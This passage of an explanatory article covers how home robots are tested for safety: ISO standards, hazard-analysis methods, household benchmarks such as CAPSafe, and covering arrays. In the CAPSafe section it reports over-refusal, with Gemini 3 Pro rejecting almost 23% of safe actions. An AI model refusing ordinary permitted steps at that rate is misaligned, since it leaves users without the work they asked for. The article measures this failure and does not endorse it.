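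Random trials in real homes, by contrast, can expose a robot to factors that nobody thought to list. A vacuum tested in enough South Korean homes might eventually have encountered someone asleep on the floor, though the trials could still have missed the accident.

Asking a language model for more hazards lengthens the list but may not broaden it much. When Song and colleagues asked one to list dangerous household situations, it kept producing slight variations on putting scissors away. They then gave several copies of the model different roles, such as gardener, engineer and homemaker, and had them build on one another's ideas. After the gardener listed sharp tools on a wet floor and the engineer listed exposed wires near water, the homemaker added kitchen appliances plugged in beside a sink.

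This produced 111 scenes. Their descriptions were more varied than those in six other collections of robot tasks when measured by shared wording, but three of those collections were more varied when measured by meaning. The experiment used an early version of GPT-4, and current models may do better. However, each role began with an object from a prepared list, so a danger involving something else could be included only if it happened to come up in the discussion.

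Lists of test hazards tend to leave out things like the clown wig in Xinjiang. Nobody has reported that the wig contributed to the accident, but a wig could cover a sensor or catch in a joint, and few engineers would think of testing a robot in one. The Good-Turing estimate can indicate how many such surprises remain only if it is based on events from real homes. If a company applies it to tests drawn from its own list, the estimate may fall close to zero even if no test involved a wig.

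## What do safety standards and benchmarks test, and what do they leave out?

A robot maker can start its list of hazards from safety standards, in which committees of engineers publish the known dangers of machines and ways to reduce them. Researchers publish benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can run the same tests on another robot or model. Unlike exhaustive testing, both can be completed, but only because they leave out nearly all the scenarios that can occur in a home.

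### How a home robot is certified

Bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publish the standards. Makers follow them voluntarily, but in practice may have little choice. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, an American trade association for automation companies, points out that makers have to comply once customers or regulators demand certification, ZDNet Korea reported in early 2026.

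The main standard for home robots is ISO 13482, first published in 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is a draft of the second edition. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed the revised text as a final draft in the approval phase, so the first edition has remained current for about 12 years.

The 2024 draft sorts the dangers common to service robots into 14 groups, including stored energy, the robot's shape, noise and heat, electromagnetic interference, motion, and errors in navigation. For most of these groups, the maker must first try to remove the danger through design, then add protective devices, and finally warn the user about any danger that remains. If a finger could get caught in the robot's elbow, for example, the maker might widen the gap at the joint, add a sensor that stops the motor, and put a warning in the manual. Engineers then check that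 these measures work.

Not every danger applies to every robot, so the maker also assesses the risks of its own robot in its intended uses. A companion document, ISO/TR 23482, covers test methods in one part and gives worked examples in another. The examples include separate risk assessments for high-risk and low-risk "mobile servant robots", according to ISO.

An annex to the 2024 draft gives an example of how to evaluate a robot's braking distance. The physics is simple. A robot that moves at speed v, takes a time t to react and then slows down at a constant rate a needs a distance of

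d = v × t + v² / (2a).

Suppose a 30 kg robot moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.2 seconds to react, then slows at 2 metres per second squared. It stops in 45 cm. If it carries a 25 kg load and its brakes can supply only the same force, it needs 66 cm. The tester therefore has to choose a speed, a load and a floor before measuring the stopping distance, and the result holds only for that combination.

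The result also has to be compared with how fast people move. The robot takes 0.7 seconds to stop without a load. In that time, an adult walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers about 1 metre, and a child running at 3 metres per second covers 2.1 metres. To stop before they meet, the robot has to detect the adult from 1.5 metres away and the child from about 2.6. The draft refers to an older standard on how fast people approach machines, and a footnote requires makers to consider whether the older standard's figures suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children".

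Requirements like these work best for dangers that depend on the machine itself, such as an overheating battery, and are less specific about what a robot decides to do. In the 2024 draft, the general requirements for "autonomous decisions and actions" take up about one page, while an annex on the performance of safety functions takes up 17. Page counts are a crude measure, and other clauses on sensing and navigation also affect the robot's decisions. Still, a detailed requirement is much easier to write for an emergency stop than for the decision to leave a tea towel beside a burner.

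Hazards from different groups can also combine to cause an accident. When a robot brakes for a child and throws hot soup, the accident involves heat, motion and an autonomous decision. A maker could deal with each of these separately and still miss the accident. Fourteen groups form 91 pairs and 364 sets of three, and the maker has to find the few that matter through its own risk assessment.

### Robots that fall over without power

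A two-legged robot can fall on someone when it loses power, so ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively, whether on two legs, four legs or wheels. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that the industry had trouble agreeing on what a humanoid is, so the committee defined the category by the danger of falling over without power.

More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard. ISO approved the project in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, so the standard should be published in about May 2028. In June 2026, ISO listed the standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, as a committee draft, an early stage at which committee members comment on the text.

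However, the standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. According to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard fills a gap between existing industrial standards. One covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that balance, and another covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around. For household robots, the committee draft refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482.

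A two-legged home robot falls under ISO 13482, a standard for service robots in general. The 2024 draft has clauses on power failure and on instability while travelling or carrying loads. But the experts who specialise in balancing robots are writing standards for factories, where a maker can keep people out of the area where a robot might fall. That may be impossible in a small kitchen.

Other standards are at an even earlier stage. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, meant to set out requirements common to industrial and service robots, was a working draft in April 2026. China's industry ministry has proposed developing at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including methods for testing what they can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026). In December 2026, Xinhua reported that the ministry was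 inviting comments on plans for mandatory standards on humanoids' electrical and mechanical safety.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards have not kept pace with the technology. Some delay is unavoidable, because a committee can't write a good test for a danger that nobody understands yet. Franklin says ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. A company that updates its policy every month would release 60 versions in five years.

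### A foot and a hedgehog

Standards committees also divide robots by what they do. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 leaves many cleaning robots and lawnmowers to separate standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission, including IEC 60335-2-107 for robot mowers. ISO 13482 still applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of them falls within its scope, so adding a vacuuming function to a general home robot doesn't exempt it.

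Testers cannot use a real child's foot to test a mower, so they use a model with a particular height, weight and stiffness. The mower may react quite differently to a body that differs from the model in any of these.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mower stops when something pushes back on its bumper with a force of at least 20 newtons. The tester uses a model foot that carries 10 kg, about half the weight of a small child. If the coefficient of friction between the foot and the grass is 0.6, the foot can resist with up to

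10 × 9.8 × 0.6 = 59 newtons

before it slides, so the mower stops every time. A hedgehog that weighs 0.8 kg can resist with only about 5 newtons. The mower can push it along or ride over it without registering a collision. Hedgehogs also tend to curl up when something threatens them, so the animal may not get out of the way.

Whether the blades then reach the hedgehog depends on the height of the mower's housing and the position of the blades. Repeating the test with the model foot won't show whether they do. A test object with the size and weight of a hedgehog could, and it would be cheap to make once somebody had thought of it.

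The same bumper on an indoor robot would miss some pets. A 3 kg cat asleep on a rug, with the same coefficient of friction, would resist with about 18 newtons, just below the limit. Whether a maker has to test for this depends partly on whom the standard protects. ISO (2014) includes domestic animals and property in the scope of the first edition of ISO 13482 "where appropriate". The scope of the 2024 draft is limited "primarily to human safety" and doesn't mention animals or property, so a robot that damaged property without hurting anyone might still count as safe.

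### Listing everything that can go wrong with one chore

In hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a method common in the car industry, engineers first list a machine's functions and ask how each could go wrong. They then pair each failure with the situations in which it might happen, and rate how badly someone could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and whether the person could avoid the harm.

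For the function "deliver a drink", part of the analysis might look like this, with illustrative ratings.

| What goes wrong | Situation | Severity | How often the situation arises | Can the person avoid harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot doesn't stop for someone | Adult, cold water | Low | Often | Usually |
| Robot doesn't stop for someone | Toddler, hot tea | High | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Robot lets go too early | Adult, hot tea | Moderate | Often | Sometimes |
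| Robot goes to the wrong person | Toddler, hot tea | High | Rarely | Rarely |

The second row would lead to a strict requirement, such as keeping hot drinks out of a toddler's reach at all times, and the engineers would demand high reliability from the parts of the robot that enforce it. The first row might need only a speed limit.

If the engineers consider six kinds of failure in each of 12 situations, one function takes 72 rows and 20 functions take 1,440. At ten minutes a row, one engineer could complete them in six weeks, so the method suits machines with a fixed set of functions.

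A robot that takes spoken requests has no such set. In the earlier count, the single pattern "put the [object] [in, on or under] the [place]" gave 7,500 requests. If each request counted as a function, the analysis would have 540,000 rows and take one engineer about 50 years. The engineers could instead treat the pattern as one function called "put something somewhere" and finish its 72 rows in a day and a half. But then a metal cup on a table and a metal cup in a microwave would share rows, and the engineers would probably miss the fire.

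Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm engineers want to prevent instead of from a list of functions. Chen and colleagues mention it as one of the manual methods that makers have traditionally used to comply with ISO 13482. Engineers diagram everything that controls the robot, including the user, the policy and the motors, along with the information each one receives. They then ask four questions about every command in the diagram, which the table applies to braking while the robot carries soup.

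| How a command can be unsafe | Example with the brakes |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when needed | The robot hits a child who runs in front of it |
| The controller gives it when it causes harm | Hard braking throws hot soup over the child |
| The timing or order is wrong | The robot brakes only once the child is too close |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot moves off while the child is still there |

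A list of malfunctions can easily miss the accident in the second row, because it happens while every part of the robot works as designed. STPA also works better for open-ended requests, because a new request usually adds no new commands to the diagram. Braking, for example, is the same command whether the robot is carrying soup or laundry.

But it can add new circumstances, which determine whether a command is safe. "Open the hand" is harmless when the robot is holding a cup over the middle of a table and dangerous when the cup is over a sleeping baby. The engineers no longer have to list endless functions, but they still have to anticipate the dangerous cases among the endless circumstances in which the robot might open its hand.

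Chen and colleagues try to automate this step with ARGOS, the system that produced the soup scenario. ARGOS picks out the important words in a request and looks up each one in a set of rules written by experts. A language model then works out how the listed properties could interact and writes a requirement that accounts for the robot's abilities. For the soup, the requirement limits how sharply the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

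A language model and human judges rated hazard scenarios from ARGOS above those from a language model working without the expert rules. They judged the quality of written scenarios, so the result doesn't show that a robot with these requirements would hurt fewer people. ARGOS attaches properties to a word only if the word is similar enough to one of the rules, with a similarity threshold of 0.7. If no rule is similar enough to "wig", ARGOS gives the language model no properties for that word.

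### What household benchmarks measure

Standards deal mostly with the machine, but researchers who study the policy, or the language model that plans for it, have developed benchmarks of household safety. SafeAgentBench (2024), one of the earlier ones, mainly tests whether a model recognises and refuses dangerous instructions. That skill is useful, but it wouldn't have prevented most of the accidents described so far. "Put the cup on the table" is a reasonable request, and the danger comes from the slippery table and the child underneath.

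Later benchmarks put more of the danger in the robot's surroundings. IS-Bench (2025) has a model control a simulated robot and checks for risks at each step, not only at the end. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), the most recent, comes from Toshiba's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, and uses much larger scenes and longer chores. The table shows the averages *CAPSafe* reports for the three benchmarks.

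| Benchmark | Hazards per scene | Objects per scene | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | Not given | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| IS-Bench | 1.9 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| CAPSafe | 12 | 96 | 21.8 |

In CAPSafe, a model reads a written description of a home and writes a plan, and a program works through the plan and checks it for hazards. No physical robot or simulated robot body carries out the plan. The description includes every relevant property, such as whether a burner is hot or a plate is metal. A model can therefore do well even if it couldn't tell a hot glass from a cold one that looks the same.

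Farag and colleagues began with 41 causes of harm, drawn from safety practice, earlier research and suggestions from language models. Each cause combines an action, one or more kinds of object, and the properties that make the action dangerous. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is dangerous only if the burner is hot. A program applied the 41 causes to 181 simulated homes and changed the properties to create safe and unsafe versions of each scene. This produced 732,370 combinations of an action and a scene, from which the team selected 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples, making them as varied as possible.

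In the simpler half of the benchmark, a model only judges whether one action is safe. The best of the nine models tested, Qwen3-32B, was right 92.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also rejected almost 23% of the safe ones. If it rejected safe steps at that rate, independently each time, a robot that used it to check every step would have less than a 1% chance of finishing a safe 20-step chore without an unnecessary refusal. Ordinary steps are probably easier to judge than the benchmark's safe examples, many of which resemble dangerous actions.

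The harder half contains 243 tasks, such as boiling a potato or making breakfast, and every task has at least one safe solution. In one, the robot has to heat a slice of potato in a microwave that has a metal spoon inside. One plate is dirty, another is made of metal, and one of the potatoes is spoiled. Afterwards, the robot has to turn off the appliances and close the fridge.

The next table shows results for four models. "Basic" means the model received two examples of ordinary plans. "With help" means it received examples of plans that avoid hazards, along with written safety guidelines, and had to check its own plan before submitting it.

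| Model | Finished the task | Caused no hazard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, basic | 93% | 37% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with help | 90% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, basic | 82% | 31% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with help | 79% | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini, basic | 83% | 30% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini, with help | 61% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B, basic | 30% | 37% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, with help | 22% | 59% | 15% |

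Part of the gap between the two halves of the benchmark arises because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of hazards. If a model avoids each hazard 91.8% of the time, which is how often Qwen3-32B recognised unsafe actions, it avoids all of 12 independent hazards only 36% of the time. But this doesn't explain Gemini's basic result. At 99.2% per hazard, it should avoid all 12 about 91% of the time, but the actual figure was 37%.

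A likely reason is that the single-action test includes a direct question about safety, while the basic planning test only requires a plan. Gemini could apparently identify metal in a microwave as a hazard, but often failed to account for it when planning a task involving a potato. With help, its result was 85%, much closer to 91%. The comparison is rough because hazards aren't independent and a model can avoid some of them by choosing a different plate.

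The safety guidelines also make the test easier in a way that wouldn't carry over to a real home. GPT-5 wrote them by summarising the hazards in the benchmark, so the models received hints about the kinds of danger they would meet. No one can do the same for household hazards that haven't been listed. For Gemini, the benchmark's guidelines alone raised the share of tasks completed safely from 36% to 67%.

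A safety score can also mislead when read without the completion rate. In the basic test, the small model Qwen3-4B caused no hazard in 37% of tasks, the same share as Gemini, but finished only a third as many. A plan that fails early has fewer chances to do damage. Checking its own plans made GPT-5-mini safer but less able to finish tasks, and its combined score fell to 48%, from 53% with examples and guidelines alone.

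The hazards also differ in severity, but a task counts as unsafe whether the model leaves a cupboard open or puts a knife in the microwave. In 62% of the tasks that Gemini finished unsafely, the cause was a hazard that remained at the end, such as an open cupboard or an appliance left on. To separate minor hazards from serious ones, Farag and colleagues had two language models rate the severity of each cause. Three human judges agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 comparisons. Even with help, Claude and GPT-5-mini triggered roughly 15% of the high-severity hazards, such as switching on a microwave with a sponge inside.

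All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the benchmark would still have other limits, which Farag and colleagues acknowledge. Its 41 causes may leave out rare hazards, and its homes mainly reflect European and North American habits, so it could miss accidents like the one in Changwon.

### What a pass is worth

Despite these gaps, a robot that has passed such tests is probably safer than one that hasn't. Many household accidents have ordinary causes, and a maker that skips the standard may repeat a mistake that others made years ago. An unsafe battery, for example, is dangerous in every home, regardless of what objects are there.

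Shared tests also let people compare products. If every maker measures braking distance with the same load on the same floor, a buyer can see which robot stops in the shortest distance. Makers that choose their own conditions can each publish a flattering number. However, small differences in test scores may not show which product is safer. Gemini scored 78% on CAPSafe, or 190 of 243 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of similar ones, its true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 83%, so a rival that scored 80% would not clearly be safer.

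Benchmarks are especially useful after an update. Engineers can't repeat years of home trials every month, but they can run the same few hundred simulated tasks overnight and see whether the new policy fails any that the old one passed. They have to compare the results task by task, because an update that fixes five tasks and breaks five others leaves the total score unchanged, even if the new failures include leaving the fridge open and putting a metal spoon in the microwave.

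This works only if engineers don't train a policy on the benchmark's own tasks or write the robot's safety rules from the benchmark's list of hazards. If they do, the score rises faster than the robot's safety in homes. Keeping some tasks secret helps, but secret tasks drawn from the same 41 causes won't test any others.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about rare accidents. By the zero-failure bound, a model that completed all 243 tasks safely could still cause a hazard in up to 1.2% of similar tasks. At one chore a day, that is up to four or five hazards a year, not counting those from outside the list.

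A robot could also pass both kinds of test without anyone having tested its body and its language model together. Suppose its battery, brakes and balance meet ISO 13482, and its language model plans every CAPSafe task safely. The standard tests how the body behaves under chosen conditions, while the benchmark tests what the model does when it knows the state of every object. To move a lamp whose cord has caught around a glass pitcher, the robot has to plan and move safely at the same time, and passing the two tests separately doesn't show that it can.

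## Can testing combinations of a few factors stand in for testing them all?

Most of the 8.3 billion scenes in the worked count differ only in ways that don't affect a given accident. If a robot drops a cup whenever the table is wet and someone bumps it, a single test with a wet table and a bump will reveal the failure, whatever the lighting or floor plan. To find such failures, the tester needs only a set of scenes that includes every combination of levels for any few factors at least once.

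Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo turned this idea into the strongest reply to the counting argument in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). Suppose every failure of a system needs at most t factors to take particular levels. Then a set of tests that includes every combination of levels of any t factors will trigger every failure, just as exhaustive testing would. Engineers call such a set a covering array, and they call a failure that needs t factors a t-way interaction. For example, a microwave oven that fails only on high power with the timer at 20 minutes has a two-way interaction.

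Kuhn and colleagues state that the argument holds only if the system's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and each factor has only a few separate levels. The argument also requires a value for t, which nobody can know in advance.

### How many conditions real failures need

To estimate t, Kuhn and colleagues compared records of past failures and counted the conditions each failure required. The records included 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States, bug reports on the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, and 329 error reports on a NASA data system that was still in development.

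The table also draws on three later accounts of these data: *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*; and a thesis, *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017).

| Software | Failures that need at most two conditions | At most three |
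|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices | 97% | 99% |
| NASA data system | 93% | 98% |
| Web server | About 70% | Almost 90% |

A single factor was enough to cause 67% of the NASA failures and about 40% of the web server's. No medical-device failure needed more than four factors, and no browser or server failure needed more than six. NIST has since found the same limit in software from other fields. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, and NIST has never seen one that needed seven. Most failures need one or two factors, and progressively fewer need three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule.

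Testing every pair is therefore a good start, but it can miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, according to Kuhn and colleagues' guide. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors when a failure would be serious. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) reports that this approach can find nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests. Researchers can only make that comparison directly on systems small enough to test exhaustively, which excludes a home robot.

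The failure records also have gaps. Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. A failure that needs seven conditions is hard to reproduce, so it may be more likely to be among the other 233, or never to have occurred during testing. Even if the 109 were a random sample, up to 2.7% of similar failures could need more than four conditions, by the zero-failure bound. The browser and server counts, however, could be too high, because Kuhn and colleagues counted every condition in an unclear report, including some that may not have mattered.

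Of the systems in these studies, the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft is probably the most like a home robot, since it chose sequences of actions without human help. Tests of all pairs of factors found over 80% of two types of planning flaw, but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interface.

Kuhn and colleagues expected failures in finished products to need more conditions than failures during development, but the data didn't show this. That is encouraging for anyone looking for rare accidents. A failure can be rare because it needs one unusual condition. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because engineers had written its software for Ariane 4, which flew with a lower horizontal velocity. A covering array tests unusual levels about as often as common ones, provided somebody has listed the unusual ones.

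### A covering array for one table

Suppose a tester varies four factors, each with two levels: the cup is empty or holds hot tea, the table is dry or wet, the robot's estimate of the table's edge is accurate or 1 cm off, and someone bumps the table or nobody does. Running every combination takes 2^4 = 16 tests. Each of the six pairs of factors has four combinations of levels, so a covering array for pairs has to include 24 combinations. Each test contains six of them, one from each pair.

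The tester can start with the four combinations of cup and table, then choose the edge estimates so that every pair of settings from these three factors appears. These are the first four tests in the table below. Only test 1 includes a bump, so a bump has not yet been paired with hot tea, a wet table or an accurate estimate. A fifth test can cover all three pairs.

| Test | Cup | Table | Edge estimate | Bump |
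|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Dry | 1 cm off | Yes |
| 2 | Empty | Wet | Accurate | No |
| 3 | Hot tea | Dry | Accurate | No |
| 4 | Hot tea | Wet | 1 cm off | No |
| 5 | Hot tea | Wet | Accurate | Yes |

Any two columns now contain all four combinations of their levels. But no test combines a wet table, a wrong estimate and a bump, so a robot that drops the cup only when all three occur together would pass all five tests.

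Covering every combination of three factors takes eight tests. One way to choose them is to list hot tea, a wet table, a wrong estimate and a bump, and run every test that includes none, two or all four of these conditions. The settings of any three factors then determine the fourth, so every combination of three appears exactly once. The cup falls in the test that includes all four conditions.

### Why the arrays stay small

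Eight tests instead of 16 is a modest saving, but it becomes enormous as the number of factors grows. If k factors have v levels each, the number of tests in a covering array is roughly proportional to

v^t × log k,

whereas exhaustive testing needs v^k. The number of factors has moved from the exponent to a logarithm. With ten on-off switches, 13 tests cover every combination of three, compared with 1,024 for all settings. These 13 tests contain 960 different combinations of three switches, because each test covers 120 of them at once.

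In a tutorial, SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, gives a larger example of 34 on-off switches, which have 2^34, or about 17 billion, possible settings. NIST's free program ACTS covers every combination of settings for any three of 25 switches in 30 tests, and for any four in 74. Scaling these counts by the logarithm of the number of switches gives about 33 and 81 tests for 34 switches.

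Adding levels to each factor increases the number of tests much more than adding factors does. According to Kuhn and colleagues' guide, ACTS covers every three-way combination of ten factors, each with four levels, in 151 tests. Increasing the number of factors to 25 raises this to 233, but increasing the number of levels to ten raises it to 2,367. NIST advises testers to keep each factor to fewer than about ten levels, but has produced test sets with more than 2,000 factors.

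The worked count has 11 factors with between 4 and 50 levels each. Covering every combination of levels for every set of t factors takes at least as many tests as the product of the t largest level counts. For pairs, the largest counts are 50 objects and 20 positions, so at least 1,000 tests are needed. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* notes that finding the smallest set of tests is a very hard problem and that practical tools only come close, so real sets are usually somewhat larger than this minimum.

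| Combinations covered | Minimum number of tests | Time at one minute a test |
|---|---|---|
| Any two factors | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| Any three | 10,000 | 1 week |
| Any four | 90,000 | 2 months |
| Any six | 4.3 million | 8 years |
| All 11 | 8.3 billion | 15,800 years |

Adding a second object multiplies the full count by 4,000, but it raises the minimum for covering every three-factor combination only from 10,000 to 50,000 tests. The tester can reduce this further by replacing the list of 50 objects with properties such as metal, sharp, fragile and heavy. This creates more factors with fewer levels each, which helps because the number of tests depends much more on levels than on factors. It also keeps the tester from mistakenly grouping a metal cup with the cushions. If "metal" is one factor and "in the microwave" is a level of another, even an array that covers only pairs includes a metal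 object in the microwave. The program has to leave out impossible combinations, such as a sharp cushion, and ACTS lets testers specify these constraints.

### What the list has to contain

A covering array for three factors is certain to include the falling cup only if the plan lists the surface, the edge error and the bump as factors. The first small plan left out the edge error and the bump, so running all 54 of its tests would still miss this accident.

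The tester also has to set each factor at the right level. Suppose, as before, that the cup stands 2.5 cm from the edge and each of the three conditions moves it 1 cm closer. If the bump used in the test moves the cup only 4 mm, the total is 2.4 cm and the cup stays on the table. The robot passes and the tester records the combination as covered, even though a 1 cm bump would have made the cup fall.

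The number of conditions needed for the accident also depends on how the tester describes the scene. If every test starts with the cup 2.5 cm from the edge, the accident needs three conditions. If the starting distance varies too, it needs four, and an array that covers every combination of three may leave it out. Small disturbances can raise the number further. If each one moves the cup 4 mm, seven are needed to push the cup over the edge, one more than the most conditions NIST has seen in any software failure.

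Testers can partly avoid this problem by choosing severe levels. A bump that moves the cup 3 cm knocks it off the table by itself, so an array for pairs, or even a test of each level on its own, would reveal the weakness. But the tester then has to decide whether such a hard bump is realistic.

A tester also has to be able to set each factor. Wetting a table is easy, but making a real robot misjudge the table's edge by exactly 1 cm is harder. The tester can shift the camera's measurement by that amount in a simulator, but in a real kitchen might use a glass table and hope that the robot misjudges the edge.

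### A simulated kitchen

In *Validating Generalist Robots with Situation Calculus and STL Falsification*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) used these ideas to test GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA model that controls humanoid robots, in RoboCasa's simulated kitchens.

They first described a kitchen with eight objects as a set of logical facts. Some facts never change, such as whether an object has a door or can go inside another. Others change as the robot works, such as where the bread is and whether the microwave is open. In the model, each action has one rule for when it is possible and another for its effects. For example, the robot can turn on the microwave only if the door is closed, everything inside is safe to heat, and at least one thing inside needs heating.

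A program then generated tasks from these actions and checked each one by working backwards from the last step. A task is impossible if it tells the robot to open the microwave twice in a row, because the door would already be open, or to put a plate in immediately after closing the door. If some starting state made a task possible, the program paired the two to form a configuration.

The table shows the results for three limits on how many grammar rules a task may use. A simple task such as "put the apple into the drawer" needs three rules, one for the action and one for each object.

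| Limit | Tasks generated | Possible tasks | All configurations | Configurations that cover pairs | Configurations that cover triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 583 | 277 | 523 | 171 | 407 |
| 10 | 4,279 | 345 | 773 | 224 | 637 |

At the highest limit, removing impossible tasks eliminated 92% of the configurations. Covering only pairs cut the remainder by 71%, but covering triples cut it by only 18%, mostly because the set was already small. Covering arrays reduce the number of tests most when there are many independent factors, but the rules of a kitchen link many of the factors in this model.

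Li and colleagues tested GR00T only at the lowest limit, because they considered such robots to be at an early stage. There were just 25 configurations, so they ran them all and didn't need a covering array. Each configuration fixed general facts but not exact details. For example, it might specify a closed door, which could mean any angle below 11 degrees. An optimisation program varied these details, trying up to five starts per configuration to find one from which the robot would fail. It scored each run by how close the robot came to missing its goal, with a negative score for a failure.

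GR00T failed in 22 of the 25 configurations, each time in the first round of the search. In one case it didn't pick up the apple it was meant to put in a drawer, and in another it didn't open the microwave. Almost any set of tests would have found these failures at single basic actions, so the experiment can't show whether covering arrays find rare combinations. The three passes are also weak evidence, because even if the starts had been random, five successes in a row would leave an upper limit of 45% on the failure rate. The score measured only whether the robot completed the task, not whether it did so safely.

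### Do learned policies follow the interaction rule?

The way programmers structure code may explain why a few conditions are usually enough to trigger a bug. A typical bug sits inside a branch that runs only if, say, the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. Each further condition requires another nested branch, and programmers seldom nest many. A neural network has no such branches and combines thousands of pixel values in every decision, so there is no obvious reason why its failures should depend on only a few factors.

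Engineers have adapted covering arrays to neural networks. The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes methods that cover combinations of image labels, of active neurons, or of regions in a compressed description of the images. But according to *TestifAI* (2026), the approach still assumes that most failures involve only a few factors.

*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three researchers with the GR00T study, tested four policies in a simulated kitchen, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Combining types of action from the benchmark's standard tasks with objects in the scene gave 234 instructions, of which 90 were enough to cover every pair. Three of the 90 were already standard tasks, which left 87 new ones. A language model classed 24 of these as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous, and human reviewers agreed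 in 85% of cases.

All four policies could do the benchmark's ten standard tasks, but none completed any of the 24 feasible new ones. In 43 of the 87 runs, one policy, OpenVLA, carried out or visibly attempted a standard task it had learned in training instead of the requested one.

In 13 runs, OpenVLA also created hazards that the instructions didn't call for. It tipped over a wine bottle three times while trying to grasp it, and dropped a bowl from a height. When told to put the rack in the stove, it switched on the stove and left it unattended. Testing pairs of actions and objects therefore revealed dangers that the ten standard tasks had not. But because the policies failed at every feasible instruction, a random selection of the 234 would probably have exposed the same weakness.

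Stronger evidence about the interaction rule comes from models that answer questions about pictures. These aren't robots, but many robot policies contain a similar model. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) blurred or otherwise distorted each picture in five ways and misspelled or reformatted each question in five ways, each at four strengths. They tested all 400 combinations of the 20 picture versions and 20 question versions, for 1,500 questions on four models.

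They then looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form and with each distortion on its own. The two most accurate models got more than a quarter of these questions wrong under at least one combination of distortions. But they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests, so an average success rate would have hidden this problem almost completely.

An array that covered all pairs of the four factors (type and strength of picture distortion, type and strength of text distortion) needed 25 tests per question. Depending on the model, these tests found only 51% to 57% of the vulnerable questions, because the failures often required particular levels of all four factors. Covering combinations of all four would have found every failure, but with four factors that means running all 400 combinations. If each distorted picture or question is treated as a single level,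 the same failures become two-way interactions, but covering those pairs also takes 400 tests.

### Values in between, and the order of events

In one of Wan and Wang's examples, a model correctly answered "black" to a question about colour in all 25 tests that combined the strongest distortions. It answered wrongly under four other combinations of blur and misspelling, including one with only the mildest blur. A tester who tried only the strongest distortions, assuming the model would then cope with milder ones, would have missed these errors.

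Many of the factors a home robot faces, such as distance, friction and light, vary continuously, so testers have to group their values. Kuhn and colleagues' 2004 paper describes tests of grouped values as only "pseudoexhaustive". Such tests can miss a hazard like the tilted tray that is safe when dry but drops its cup when wet. If a tester chooses tilts of 5 and 20 degrees, the cup stays in place at 5 degrees and slides at 20, whether the tray is wet or dry. Water changes the result only at tilts between about 9 and 17 degrees, which the tester hasn't tried.

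The other condition, about sequences of events, matters even more in a home. Each test in an ordinary covering array describes a single scene, but the danger from the cloth with paint inside depends on what happened to it earlier. Testers can add the previous chore as a factor, but a longer history needs many more factors.

The NIST guide includes a chapter on a related tool, the sequence-covering array, which is a set of tests in which any t events appear in every possible order. For pairs of events, two tests are enough for any number of chores: the robot does them all in one order, then in reverse. If the list includes mopping the floor and carrying soup, the robot will mop before carrying soup in one of the two tests. But if it folds laundry for an hour in between, the floor will be dry by the time it picks up the soup. The tests will then have covered both orders of the two chores without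 the robot ever carrying soup across a wet floor.

### Random tests at the same cost

Instead of using a covering array, a tester could choose the level of each factor at random, with each level equally likely. A wet table would then be as likely as a dry one, unlike in tests sampled from ordinary use. Kuhn and colleagues' guide compares such random tests with covering arrays of the same size.

For ten factors with four levels each, a covering array of 151 tests includes every combination of levels for any three factors. A set of 151 random tests includes about 90% of these combinations, and random testing needs over 900 tests to include them all. The difference in coverage shrinks as the total number of factors or the number in each combination grows. For 20 factors with ten levels each, a random set as large as the array covering every four-factor combination includes more than 99% of those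 combinations.

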